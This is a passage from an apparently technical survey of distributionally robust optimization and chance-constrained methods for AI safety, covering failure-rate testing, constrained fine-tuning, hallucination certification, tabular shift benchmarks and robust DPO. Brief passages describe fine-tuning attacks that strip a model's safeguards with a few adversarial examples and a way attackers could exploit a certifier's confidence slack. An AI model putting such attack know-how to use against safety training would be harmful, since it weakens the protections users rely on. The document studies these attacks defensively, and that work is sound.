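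These counts don't depend on the size of the model, but they are valid only if the tests played no part in choosing it. If a developer finds failures, retrains the model to fix them and runs the same tests again, a result with no failures no longer supports the bound.

The tests must also come from the distribution the claim is about. Suppose the developer wants a 1% limit to hold even if deployment makes some prompts up to 20 times as common as in testing. The failure rate in testing must then be at most 0.05%, and showing this takes 5,990 tests without a failure. Prompts that could never occur in testing remain outside the guarantee. For very rare harms, the number of tests becomes impractical, so developers need methods that estimate a failure rate without waiting to observe failures.

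### Limits on average cost

Another way to constrain a language model is to limit its average cost. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply to text. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, a word or part of a word. The model should maximize its expected reward while keeping the expected total of each kind of cost within a budget:

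$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_j(x_t,a_t)\Big]\le\xi_j .$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing tokens, $r$ is the reward, $c_j$ measures an unwanted property such as toxicity, $\xi_j$ is the limit on it, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later tokens.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains language models in this way. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) explain in *Beyond Average Safety*. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on harm and adjusts in response to constraint violations.

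A model with a low average cost can still, on rare occasions, give disastrous answers. A model that incurs a cost of 1 on every answer has the same average cost as one that incurs a cost of 100 on 1% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The first model satisfies a chance constraint that allows a cost above 10 in at most 0.5% of answers, while the second violates it. But a model with a cost of a million on 0.4% of its answers could also satisfy this constraint, even though it would violate a limit on the average cost. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent if the cost only records whether an answer is harmful and there is no discounting.

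Chen, As and Krause use this framework to motivate a safe region that they learn from labelled examples. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, in the space of the model's internal representations. When a representation leaves the region during generation, their method steers it back inside. The distance from a point to a flat boundary is easy to calculate, so such a region could also supply the distances that the Wasserstein condition needs, but they would be distances to a classifier's boundary rather than to actual harm. The classifier's test accuracy was between 84% and 91% on three models, so its errors could easily outweigh a tolerance of 1%.

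### Fine-tuning under a chance constraint

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Attackers can also exploit fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used it to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards with as few as ten adversarial examples. Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to limit this damage.

Their method needs a safety dataset of prompts $x_i$ with safe responses $y_i$. For each pair, they measure how much less likely the safe response has become than under a reference model, the model before fine-tuning:

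$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x_i) - \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The constraint allows this degradation to exceed a threshold $\tau$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the safety dataset. In the main experiments, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 5%. A degradation of 0.1 means the safe response has become about 10% less likely.

To obtain a useful gradient, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of violations with the same ramp that Nemirovski and Shapiro use:

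$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)\le\alpha.$$

The paper fixes the scale at $\beta=10$ instead of optimizing it. With $\tau=0.1$, each term is then $10\Delta_i$ if the degradation is positive and zero otherwise. The constraint therefore limits the average degradation to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is still a limit on an average, despite the paper's title, but unlike in an ordinary average, improvements on some prompts cannot offset losses on others. The constraint also limits severity. If only one example in 1,000 gets worse, its degradation can be at most 5, and a degradation of 5 makes the safe response about 150 times less likely.

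The constraint then modifies each training step. Let $L$ be the loss on the new task and $G$ the left-hand side of the constraint minus $\alpha$, so that $G\le0$ when the constraint holds. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L$. The method uses the closest direction $d$ that satisfies $\nabla G^\top d\le-\kappa G$, which is

$$d = -\nabla L-\lambda\nabla G,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-\nabla G^\top\nabla L+\kappa G}{\|\nabla G\|^2}\right).$$

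Below the limit, $G$ may rise, but the permitted rate falls as $G$ approaches the limit. At the limit, $G$ may not rise, and above it, $G$ must fall. If the ordinary step already meets these conditions, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is unchanged. The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly $G$ may approach the limit during training.

The guarantee that training stays within the limit assumes exact values of $G$ and its gradient. In the experiments, each step estimates them from ten safety examples, so sampling noise can cause violations. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

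Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on two Qwen models and one Llama model with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels, to create a reference model. They then fine-tuned the reference model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and the rest from one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News), or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A classifier graded the models' answers to 700 other harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The table shows the share of answers the classifier flagged as harmful, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models.

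| Model | Reference | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, constrained | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

The constrained models stayed close to their references, and the results for AG News were similar. When the researchers raised the share of harmful data from 5% to 50% on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, the rate of harmful answers rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it.

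The constraint's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On SST-2, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On GSM8K it fell from 63.3% to 26.7%, about the same as the model's 28.0% before fine-tuning. The constrained GSM8K results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. SafeLoRA, a simpler method that modifies the weight changes after fine-tuning, nearly matched the constrained model on SST-2, with 36.3% harmful answers and 95.2% accuracy. On GSM8K it had about the same harm rate but only 13.5% accuracy.

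### What the 5% tolerance limits

A tolerance of 5% was compatible with a harm rate of 34% because the constraint limits deterioration from the reference model, not harm itself. If the reference model already gives a harmful answer to a prompt, the fine-tuned model can do the same without counting as worse. The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal. It was a poor choice for two of the models, because the initial safety training had raised the share of harmful answers from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% for the Llama model, and the constraint then preserved these worse levels.

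The constraint also measures the likelihood of one written response, whereas the test grades the answers that the model generates. The link between the two appears weak. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied the tolerance from 1% to 20% on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, the harm rate stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, so a developer could not get fewer harmful answers by tightening the tolerance.

More worryingly, constrained fine-tuning led to more harmful answers when it started from a safer reference model. The safety training stage of Antibody, another defence, reduced harmful answers to 20.4% on the same model. Constrained fine-tuning on SST-2 then raised the rate to 37.8%, compared with 34.0% from the ordinary reference. With Antibody's own fine-tuning stage instead, the rate was 27.3%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the likelihood of the safe responses doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and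 that a safer reference may need a tighter threshold, which they did not try.

Finally, the constraint applies to one fixed safety dataset, with no ambiguity set around it. The test prompts were new but came from the same collection, so the results give little evidence about other kinds of prompt. Even within the collection, a change in frequencies could be a problem, because the 5% of prompts on which degradation is allowed would make up all of the traffic if they became 20 times as common. A robust version would need a much smaller tolerance or a wider range of safety data.

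### Certifying one prompt at a time

A chance constraint can also apply to the randomness in a model's answers to a single prompt. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses this approach to limit hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The system generates several answers to a question, and an automatic verifier marks each one as valid or invalid. After $n$ answers, the true rate of invalid answers lies within

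$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

of the observed rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every $n$ simultaneously, so the system can check after each answer and stop early. If the whole interval is within the risk budget, the system returns the next answer it generates. If the whole interval is above the budget, or if the system reaches its maximum number of samples, it gives no answer.

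Mohandas tested the method on Llama-3.3-70B with a risk budget of 40%, a confidence level of 95% and at most 40 samples per question. The system certified all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no invalid answers among those the system returned.

But the reported sample counts do not match the stated bound. Under the formula, certifying a question with a 40% budget takes at least 17 valid answers in a row, and rejecting it takes at least seven invalid answers. The reported averages are only 9.3 samples for easy questions and 6.1 for hard ones. The experiments therefore cannot have applied the bound as written, and they do not confirm its guarantee.

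Smaller budgets would also require many samples. With 40 samples, the bound cannot certify a rate below about 26%, even if every answer is valid. Certifying a budget of 1% would take about 32,300 valid answers to a single question, compared with 299 for a test whose sample size the developer fixes in advance. This is mainly because the bound does not account for the low variance of rare events.

Despite these problems, the approach has one advantage over the others in this section: it makes no assumption about which prompts users will send. It depends instead on independent samples and an accurate verifier. If the verifier is accurate and fast enough to check dozens of trial answers, the system could also use it to check the answer it returns, which would prevent errors more directly.

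Attackers can also exploit the remaining 5%. Suppose they send only questions for which half of the answers are invalid. Under a 40% budget, the system should reject all of these, but it may wrongly certify up to one in 20. Every answer it returns then comes from a question that exceeds the budget, so about half of the returned answers are invalid. The 95% confidence applies to each question before the system decides whether to certify it, not to the set of questions it certifies.

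## The size of the ambiguity set and the record on real shifts

Every guarantee so far holds for a stated radius, which the planner still has to choose. The radius may have to cover sampling error, the gap between the observed data and the distribution that produced them. This gap shrinks at a calculable rate as the data grow. The radius may also have to cover a change in the distribution after release. The size of that change does not depend on the amount of data, so the planner needs outside knowledge to estimate it.

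Suppose the assistant's developer has logged 10,000 prompts and found the same nominal mix as before. If all types are at distance 1 from each other, the developer can be about 99% confident that a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.008 contains the mix that produced the log. The original version's worst-case harm rate over that ball is 0.108%. With a million prompts, a radius of 0.0008 is enough, and the worst-case harm rate falls to 0.072%. If hostile prompts then rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, replacing routine ones, the new mix is at distance 0.02 from the old one and has a harm rate of 0.168%, however long the log was. Neither ball contains the new mix, and the bound from the longer log is further below the actual harm rate.

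### Sampling error in many dimensions

The classical rule of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn makes the radius just large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, review this rule and its successors. For $n$ data points with $d$ numbers each, the radius is of the order

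$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,d)}.$$

In $d > 2$ dimensions, halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions and about $10^{301}$ times as much for an embedding with 1,000 components.

The rate is so slow because data points are far apart in high dimensions. Cutting each side of a unit cube into ten parts gives 10 cells in one dimension and 10 billion in ten dimensions. A sample of a million points leaves almost all of the 10 billion cells empty, so turning the sample into a smooth distribution means moving most of the probability a long way.

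Later results avoid this rate by not requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. The planner wants a bound on the losses of the models under consideration, and that bound can hold even if the ball misses the true distribution. Li and colleagues credit Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) with showing that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is enough for linear models and some other structured ones. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) reached the same order by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best parameters as the true one. Gao (2023) proved finite-sample guarantees whose rate does not depend on the dimension. At the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, halving the radius takes four times as much data in any dimension, although the constants can still be large.

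All these radii go to zero as the data grow, and DRO with a radius of zero is ERM. Li and colleagues conclude that DRO in this form protects against overfitting (fitting accidental features of the sample) but not against shifts of any real size. It would give a model trained on billions of examples almost no protection. There are exceptions, such as a 2023 result by Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick that allows the radius to stay above zero.

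### Choosing a radius from past shifts

Many planners choose the radius by trying several values on held-out data, or adjust it simply to make the plan more or less cautious. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that choosing the radius heuristically gives up the guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution. Conformal prediction uses the errors on past cases to set a threshold that the error on a new case will stay below with a stated probability. It can suggest a reasonable scale for the radius, but it controls only one quantile of the errors and doesn't guarantee that the true distribution is inside the ball.

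*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) centers the ball on a predictive model's forecast instead of on the observed data, and calibrates the radius with a conformal procedure. A developer could calibrate a radius in a similar way from past shifts. If the developer has measured 19 month-to-month changes in the mix of prompts, and the next change comes from the same process, the chance that it exceeds the largest of the 19 is at most 1 in 20. A product launch or a newly published attack would break the condition that the process stays the same.

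When data come from several regions or periods, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each. The planner then keeps the setting with the best average result. This tests the model on shifts that really happened, but it relies on the next shift resembling earlier ones.

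### Trading coverage against caution

Most DRO theory bounds either the loss without any shift or the loss under the worst distribution in the ball. Li and colleagues instead study how a robust decision performs under a particular deployment distribution $Q$. They measure the decision's excess loss, which is its average loss under $Q$ minus the lowest average loss any decision could achieve under $Q$.

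Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between the training distribution $P$ and $Q$, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of the loss for any decision. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, their bound has the form

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; L\,\max(D-\varepsilon,\,0) + \Lambda(\varepsilon) + C.$$

The first term accounts for the part of the shift that lies outside the ball. The second is the loss due to caution, measured as the difference between the worst-case loss over the ball and the average loss under $P$ for the decision that is best under $P$. The last term, $C$, does not depend on the radius and contains a statistical error of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the difference between the lowest achievable losses under $P$ and under $Q$. For ERM the bound is $LD$ plus similar constants.

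Increasing the radius lowers the first term at the rate $L$ until the ball reaches $Q$, while $\Lambda$ can never rise faster than $L$. The bound therefore cannot get worse as $\varepsilon$ increases to $D$, the true size of the shift, and any further increase cannot improve it, so $D$ is the best radius for this bound.

For example, let $L=5$ and $D=0.1$, and suppose the worst-case loss of the decision that is best under $P$ rises by 2 per unit of radius. Ignoring $C$, the bound is 0.5 for ERM, 0.35 at a radius of 0.05, and 0.2 at a radius of 0.1. At a radius of 0.25, the bound is 0.5 again, so overestimating the shift by a factor of 2.5 eliminates the gain over ERM. If the worst-case loss rose by 5 per unit instead, no radius would improve on ERM's bound.

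A smaller theoretical bound on the loss does not always mean a smaller actual loss. Li and colleagues give an example in which the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and every observed outcome is $z=1$. ERM chooses $x=1$, which gives zero loss on the data. DRO makes the same choice at every radius below 1. If the outcome changes to $z=3$ after release, that choice has a loss of 2, while $x=1/3$ would have had none.

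### Setting an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, does without a radius. The planner states an acceptable average loss $\tau$ and looks for the decision whose loss rises above $\tau$ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data:

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge 0}\; k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta,z)] \le \tau + k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\;\text{ for every } Q.$$

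$k$ measures fragility. If the limit on the harm rate is 0.1%, both versions of the assistant qualify, and robust satisficing selects the retrained one because its $k$ is lower, at about 1.9 percentage points per unit of distance compared with 5.0 for the original. If the limit is 0.07%, only the original qualifies.

Li and colleagues show that the excess loss is then at most $kD$, plus the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest average loss on the data, plus constants. Since $k$ never exceeds $L$, the method reduces how much each unit of shift adds to the bound, whereas DRO reduces the distance that counts towards it. In the example with $|1-xz|$, a tolerance of 0.6 leads to $x=0.4$. The loss is then 0.6 on the original data, where ERM has none, but only 0.2 when the outcome moves to 3.

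DRO has the better bound when the planner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the planner can set the radius to that size. If the planner knows only the direction, robust satisficing can have the better bound, provided that the planner's guess of the size is far too low.

The experiments agree only in part, because the direction of the shift also matters. In a newsvendor problem with two products, running out cost three times as much as overstocking for the first product and five times as much for the second, so both DRO and robust satisficing favoured the second. When Li and colleagues gave the methods the size of the shift and drew 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which on the whole did worse than ERM. DRO beat ERM by a wide margin when demand for the second product rose, but could do worse than ERM when demand rose mainly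 for the first.

These gains depended on restricting the ambiguity set, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball of order 1 leads to the same newsvendor order as ERM, as in the earlier example with 117 papers. Li and colleagues avoided this by allowing only normal distributions with a fixed covariance, so only average demand could change. A developer who trains with a general Wasserstein ball and sees no change in the model may have the same problem, and a larger radius won't fix it.

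Their second application is a network of ten stores that order stock before they know demand, then move stock between them or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand was 20 units per store in the training data and then rose by a distance of 4, or about 1.3 units per store if the rise is even. The planner knew the direction of the shift but had to guess its size. When the guess was too low, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing did best when the guess was much too low. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of early orders. At 5 per unit, DRO led to such large early orders that emergency costs were already near zero, so the additional stock was wasted and DRO cost far more than both alternatives. At 20 per unit, DRO led to smaller early orders and could cost less than robust satisficing.

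The same asymmetry applies to AI safety. If a precaution imposes only a small burden, such as a short clarifying question from an assistant, DRO with too large a radius may lead the system to take it almost everywhere, and the total burden can exceed the harm prevented.

### Why the planner has to know something about the shift

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They say this in their introduction without proof, but a short argument supports it. Suppose all inputs after release are of a new kind, and the right answer to each is either yes or no. In one world the answers follow some rule, and in another every answer is the opposite. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any method produces the same model in both.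 If that model is wrong on 30% of inputs in one world, it is wrong on 70% in the other. Its error rate in the less favourable world is therefore at least 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

The argument also applies to familiar inputs if the shift can change the right answers. DRO avoids this problem only because the ambiguity set excludes one of the two worlds or limits its weight, and the data alone cannot justify that exclusion.

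But partial knowledge is often available. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a heart disease study with too many older men. The researchers cannot sample from the general population, but they may know that its average age is between 40 and 45. The method picks the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the study data among all those with an average age in that range. In effect, it reweights the participants just enough to correct the average age. It then builds a divergence ball around the result to allow for sampling error. The probability that the resulting bound fails shrinks roughly like $e^{-rn}$, where $r$ is the radius of the ball and $n$ is the number of participants.

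This design uses the known average to account for the shift and the ball to account only for sampling error, so the ball's radius can safely shrink as the data grow. If the assistant's developer knows that hostile prompts will make up 3% of traffic, the method raises their share to 3% and scales down the other two types in proportion. The harm rate is then 0.168%, and a small ball around this mix covers the estimation error.

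The bound's weakness is that it assumes the deployment distribution is the one closest to the data. If the extra hostile prompts use a new technique, the bound can be wrong even when their share is exactly 3%.

### Natural shifts in census and traffic data

Whether DRO helps in practice depends on what real shifts look like. In 2021, the benchmark collections WILDS and DomainBed tested many robust methods on ready-made shifts, such as tissue images from a new hospital or sketches in place of photographs. Carefully tuned ERM was hard to beat on either. Duan and colleagues object that benchmarks like DomainBed are of limited use for real applications because their designers made sure that some features predict the label equally well everywhere, which means the benchmarks mainly test covariate shift.

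Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked for natural shifts in five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They found 169 pairs of places or periods in which a model trained on one lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy on the other. They compared the model's errors across each pair on inputs common in both, and attributed any increase to concept shift and the rest of the drop to covariate shift. Concept shift explained more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, though another passage in the paper puts the figure at 80%.

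One task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. A model trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and concept shift accounted for 89% of the loss. The gap was widest for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was the reason, since Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico and such jobs depend on communication. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census, the loss fell to 2.1 points. The same addition made no significant difference when the model moved from California to South Dakota.

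A Wasserstein ball that allowed labels to change could have covered the original shift, but its worst case would have changed labels where the model was most vulnerable rather than among graduates in Puerto Rico. The extra column of data solved most of the problem because it addressed the cause.

### How DRO compared with ordinary training

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods in seven of these settings, using more than 86,000 configurations. Six were natural shifts, and the team constructed the seventh by changing the mix of ages. The DRO methods were CVaR, chi-squared balls, versions of both that resist outliers, and group DRO. These methods were competitive in three settings and fell behind in the other four, and their results varied a lot with the configuration.

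Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, did well in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between the two distributions as other methods did. Their advantage after the shift seems to come from fitting the training data better, not from robustness. Liu and colleagues also put DRO at a disadvantage by combining it with simple neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data.

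A later version of the study covered 172 pairs of distributions from eight datasets, with 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its settings affected performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius. This is a reason for a developer with a limited budget to improve the base model before comparing Wasserstein balls with divergence balls.

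*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reached a similar conclusion after comparing 19 types of model, including DRO and group DRO, on 15 prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare. Accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it, so the best model on the original data was usually a good choice for the new data. Accuracy before the shift and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift.

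The relationship between accuracy before and after a shift was much less reliable in the study by Liu and colleagues. Accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after it when the mix of ages changed, 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico, and only 4% when a model of accident severity moved from California to Oregon. Duan and colleagues count TableShift among the benchmarks that mainly test covariate shift, which may explain the difference. If concept shift is strong, good results on the original distribution are little help in choosing which model to deploy.

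Duan and colleagues describe a commercial case with both kinds of shift. An American online shop trained models to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year, using data on customers who joined between January and September 2012. In October 2012, after years of discounts of 20% or less, the shop launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion. On customers who joined a year later, AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a tree ensemble. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random departing customer above a random loyal one, so 0.5 is chance. The promotion had attracted different customers and had also reversed how some of the data related to leaving. Large email discounts went with a higher risk of leaving before the promotion and a lower risk afterwards.

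To cover such cases, Duan and colleagues propose an ambiguity set with separate limits for covariate and concept shift. For concept shift, they look for cases where models trained on other periods or regions disagree with the current one. This ties the worst case to disagreements that have occurred, but the set would still omit an unprecedented reversal.

### When DRO did help

Liu and colleagues found that DRO's accuracy rose markedly when they chose its settings using a small labelled sample from the new distribution. Tree ensembles also gained from this, but methods that rebalance the data gained little. An ambiguity set built without any information about the target directs much of its protection at shifts that never happen, and even a small sample can correct this.

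DRO has also done well when the ambiguity set matches the shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies group DRO to TabPFN, a large model that predicts the label of a new table row by attending to similar labelled rows. The method changes only 8,320 of TabPFN's parameters (0.016%), which control how the model distributes that attention. It forms its own groups by clustering the training data within each label. The paper tests it on groups defined by a label and an attribute, such as a personal characteristic.

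| Average worst-group accuracy | Five tabular benchmarks | Income, same US state | Income, different US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble | 46.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN without adaptation | 47.9% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN with group DRO | 72.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |

The improvement on the five benchmarks comes from the objective, not the extra training. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM, worst-group accuracy was 47.3%. They repeated the comparison with four other sets of parameters, and DRO was ahead by at least 20 points each time. Average accuracy across the groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%.

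In a simulation, Kim and colleagues found that the change worked by shifting attention toward labelled rows from the same group. For a typical row from a small group, the share of attention on those rows rose from 23% before adaptation to 56% after.

Part of the gain may come simply from predicting the rare label more often, since each test group contains only one label and the measures count all groups equally. The gains were also much smaller for income, at about 4 points, and within Massachusetts group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, perhaps because the clusters did not match the groups in the test. A second version of the method, which takes the worst mixture of predictions based on different subsets of the data, did better when the model moved between states, with an average of 71.9%.

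These results differ from those in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), where tree ensembles held up well against robust methods on small groups. In the new tests, even an older method that applies group DRO to clusters reached 62.9% on the five benchmarks, well ahead of XGBoost. Whether DRO outperforms trees therefore seems to depend on the datasets and on how the researchers define the groups.

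The studies measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Kim and colleagues measured how well models did on their worst group, which is what group DRO optimizes, and the main difficulty in the five benchmarks was that some groups were rare. Liu and colleagues mostly compared average accuracy after shifts that had changed the correct answers, and reweighting the old data cannot reproduce such shifts.

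### From tables to text

Concept shift may be rarer in text than in tables. Liu and colleagues suggest that a text or an image usually contains most of the information needed to label it, whereas a table leaves out many relevant facts. This is plausible for a task like judging whether a film review is positive. It is less plausible for judging harm, because a prompt may not include the sender's intentions or the assistant's tools, just as the census data did not record who spoke English. In such cases, giving the model the missing context could help more than enlarging the ambiguity set.

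DRO's poor results against tree ensembles matter less for language models, since trees are not a serious alternative there. But most of the tabular datasets have fewer than 50 columns, so the problem of dimension is far worse for text. The tabular studies also measure changes of several percentage points in accuracy, while a safety case may depend on a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. A method could raise or lower that rate without noticeably changing its results on these benchmarks.

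The most transferable result is probably that a small sample from the new distribution is useful. A developer could release a model to a limited group of users, grade some of their conversations, and use the results to choose the ambiguity set and its radius before a wider release. This works for ordinary changes in traffic if the first users resemble the later ones. It is less useful against attackers, who may hold back a technique until the model is available to everyone.

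## Robust preference training of language models

Language models get much of their behaviour from preference training, in which people or a scoring model compare pairs of answers and the language model learns to favour the winners. Later users may have different preferences from the people who made the comparisons. When they ask about stress at work, for example, one population may want sympathy and another practical steps. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate two robust versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), and several later methods build on them.

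### How DPO works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two main stages. The developer first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this second stage. The reward model typically relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

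DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. If $\pi$ is the best language model for the reward $r$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the developer can express the probability of each human choice through the language model itself and skip the reward model. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

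$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m),\qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The margin $m$ starts at 0, where the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the margin to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.626.

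DPO minimizes the average loss over the observed comparisons, so it is a form of ERM. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the sympathetic answer about stress. The average loss reaches its minimum, 0.325, at a margin of $\log 9\approx2.2$ in favour of sympathy. If opinion later splits evenly, the loss rises to 1.204. A developer who wants to guard against the minority growing to as much as 30% would choose a smaller margin of $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$, which still favours the sympathetic answer. This robust model's loss is 0.441 on the original mix and 0.780 after the even split.

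### From the min-max problem to the training code

Each data point $z$ consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. In the ideal problem, the developer minimizes the worst-case average DPO loss over a ball of distributions around the observed data. Xu and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball for Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and a Kullback–Leibler ball for Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO). They cannot solve either problem exactly for a language model, so they train with approximations.

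WDPO starts from the gradient penalty for Wasserstein balls of order 2, which is the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the loss. In the theorem that Xu and colleagues cite for this step, the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows, which suits sampling error. For a ball large enough to include a real change in users' preferences, the penalty is only an approximation.

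A slope also requires a continuous input, but text consists of discrete tokens. According to the appendix, the training code takes the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, the part of the network that turns each token into a vector. The penalty therefore discourages models whose loss changes quickly when these vectors change slightly. The preference label stays fixed, so reversing a preference would require swapping the two answers, which usually takes far more than a small change in their vectors. As implemented, WDPO thus protects against something like slight rewording, although its motivating example is a disagreement about which of the same two answers is better.

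The code also replaces the root-mean-square slope with the mean squared slope, because each processor handles only a few examples at a time and its estimate of the root is noisy. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that $\sqrt x\le x$ when $x\ge1$, where $x$ is the mean squared slope. Below 1 the inequality reverses, so the new penalty is smaller than the one in the theorem. If the root-mean-square slope is 0.2, for example, the new penalty is a fifth as large.

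The squared penalty is better justified by the method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, which fixes a Lagrange multiplier on squared distance instead of a radius. By the earlier small-radius calculation, a squared penalty with coefficient $c$ corresponds to a multiplier of $1/(4c)$, and the worst-case distribution then lies at a radius of about $2c$ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss. With $c=0.005$, one of the values in the experiments, the radius is 1% of that slope. The radius therefore shrinks as training flattens the loss.

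KLDPO applies the exponential weights of a Kullback–Leibler ball within each batch of comparisons. The developer sets a temperature $\tau$, which replaces $\gamma$ in the earlier formula, so a lower temperature gives high losses more weight. The algorithm also subtracts the batch average $\bar\ell$ from each loss, which makes no difference if the code then rescales the weights to sum to 1. But the appendix describes an extra step that gathers the losses from all processors to estimate $\bar\ell$ more accurately, which suggests that the code may not rescale the weights. If so, batches with uneven losses would also produce larger updates.

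With rescaled weights, the example about stress has a simple solution. The losses on the two kinds of comparison differ by exactly the margin, and training settles at

$$m=\frac{\log 9}{1+1/\tau}.$$

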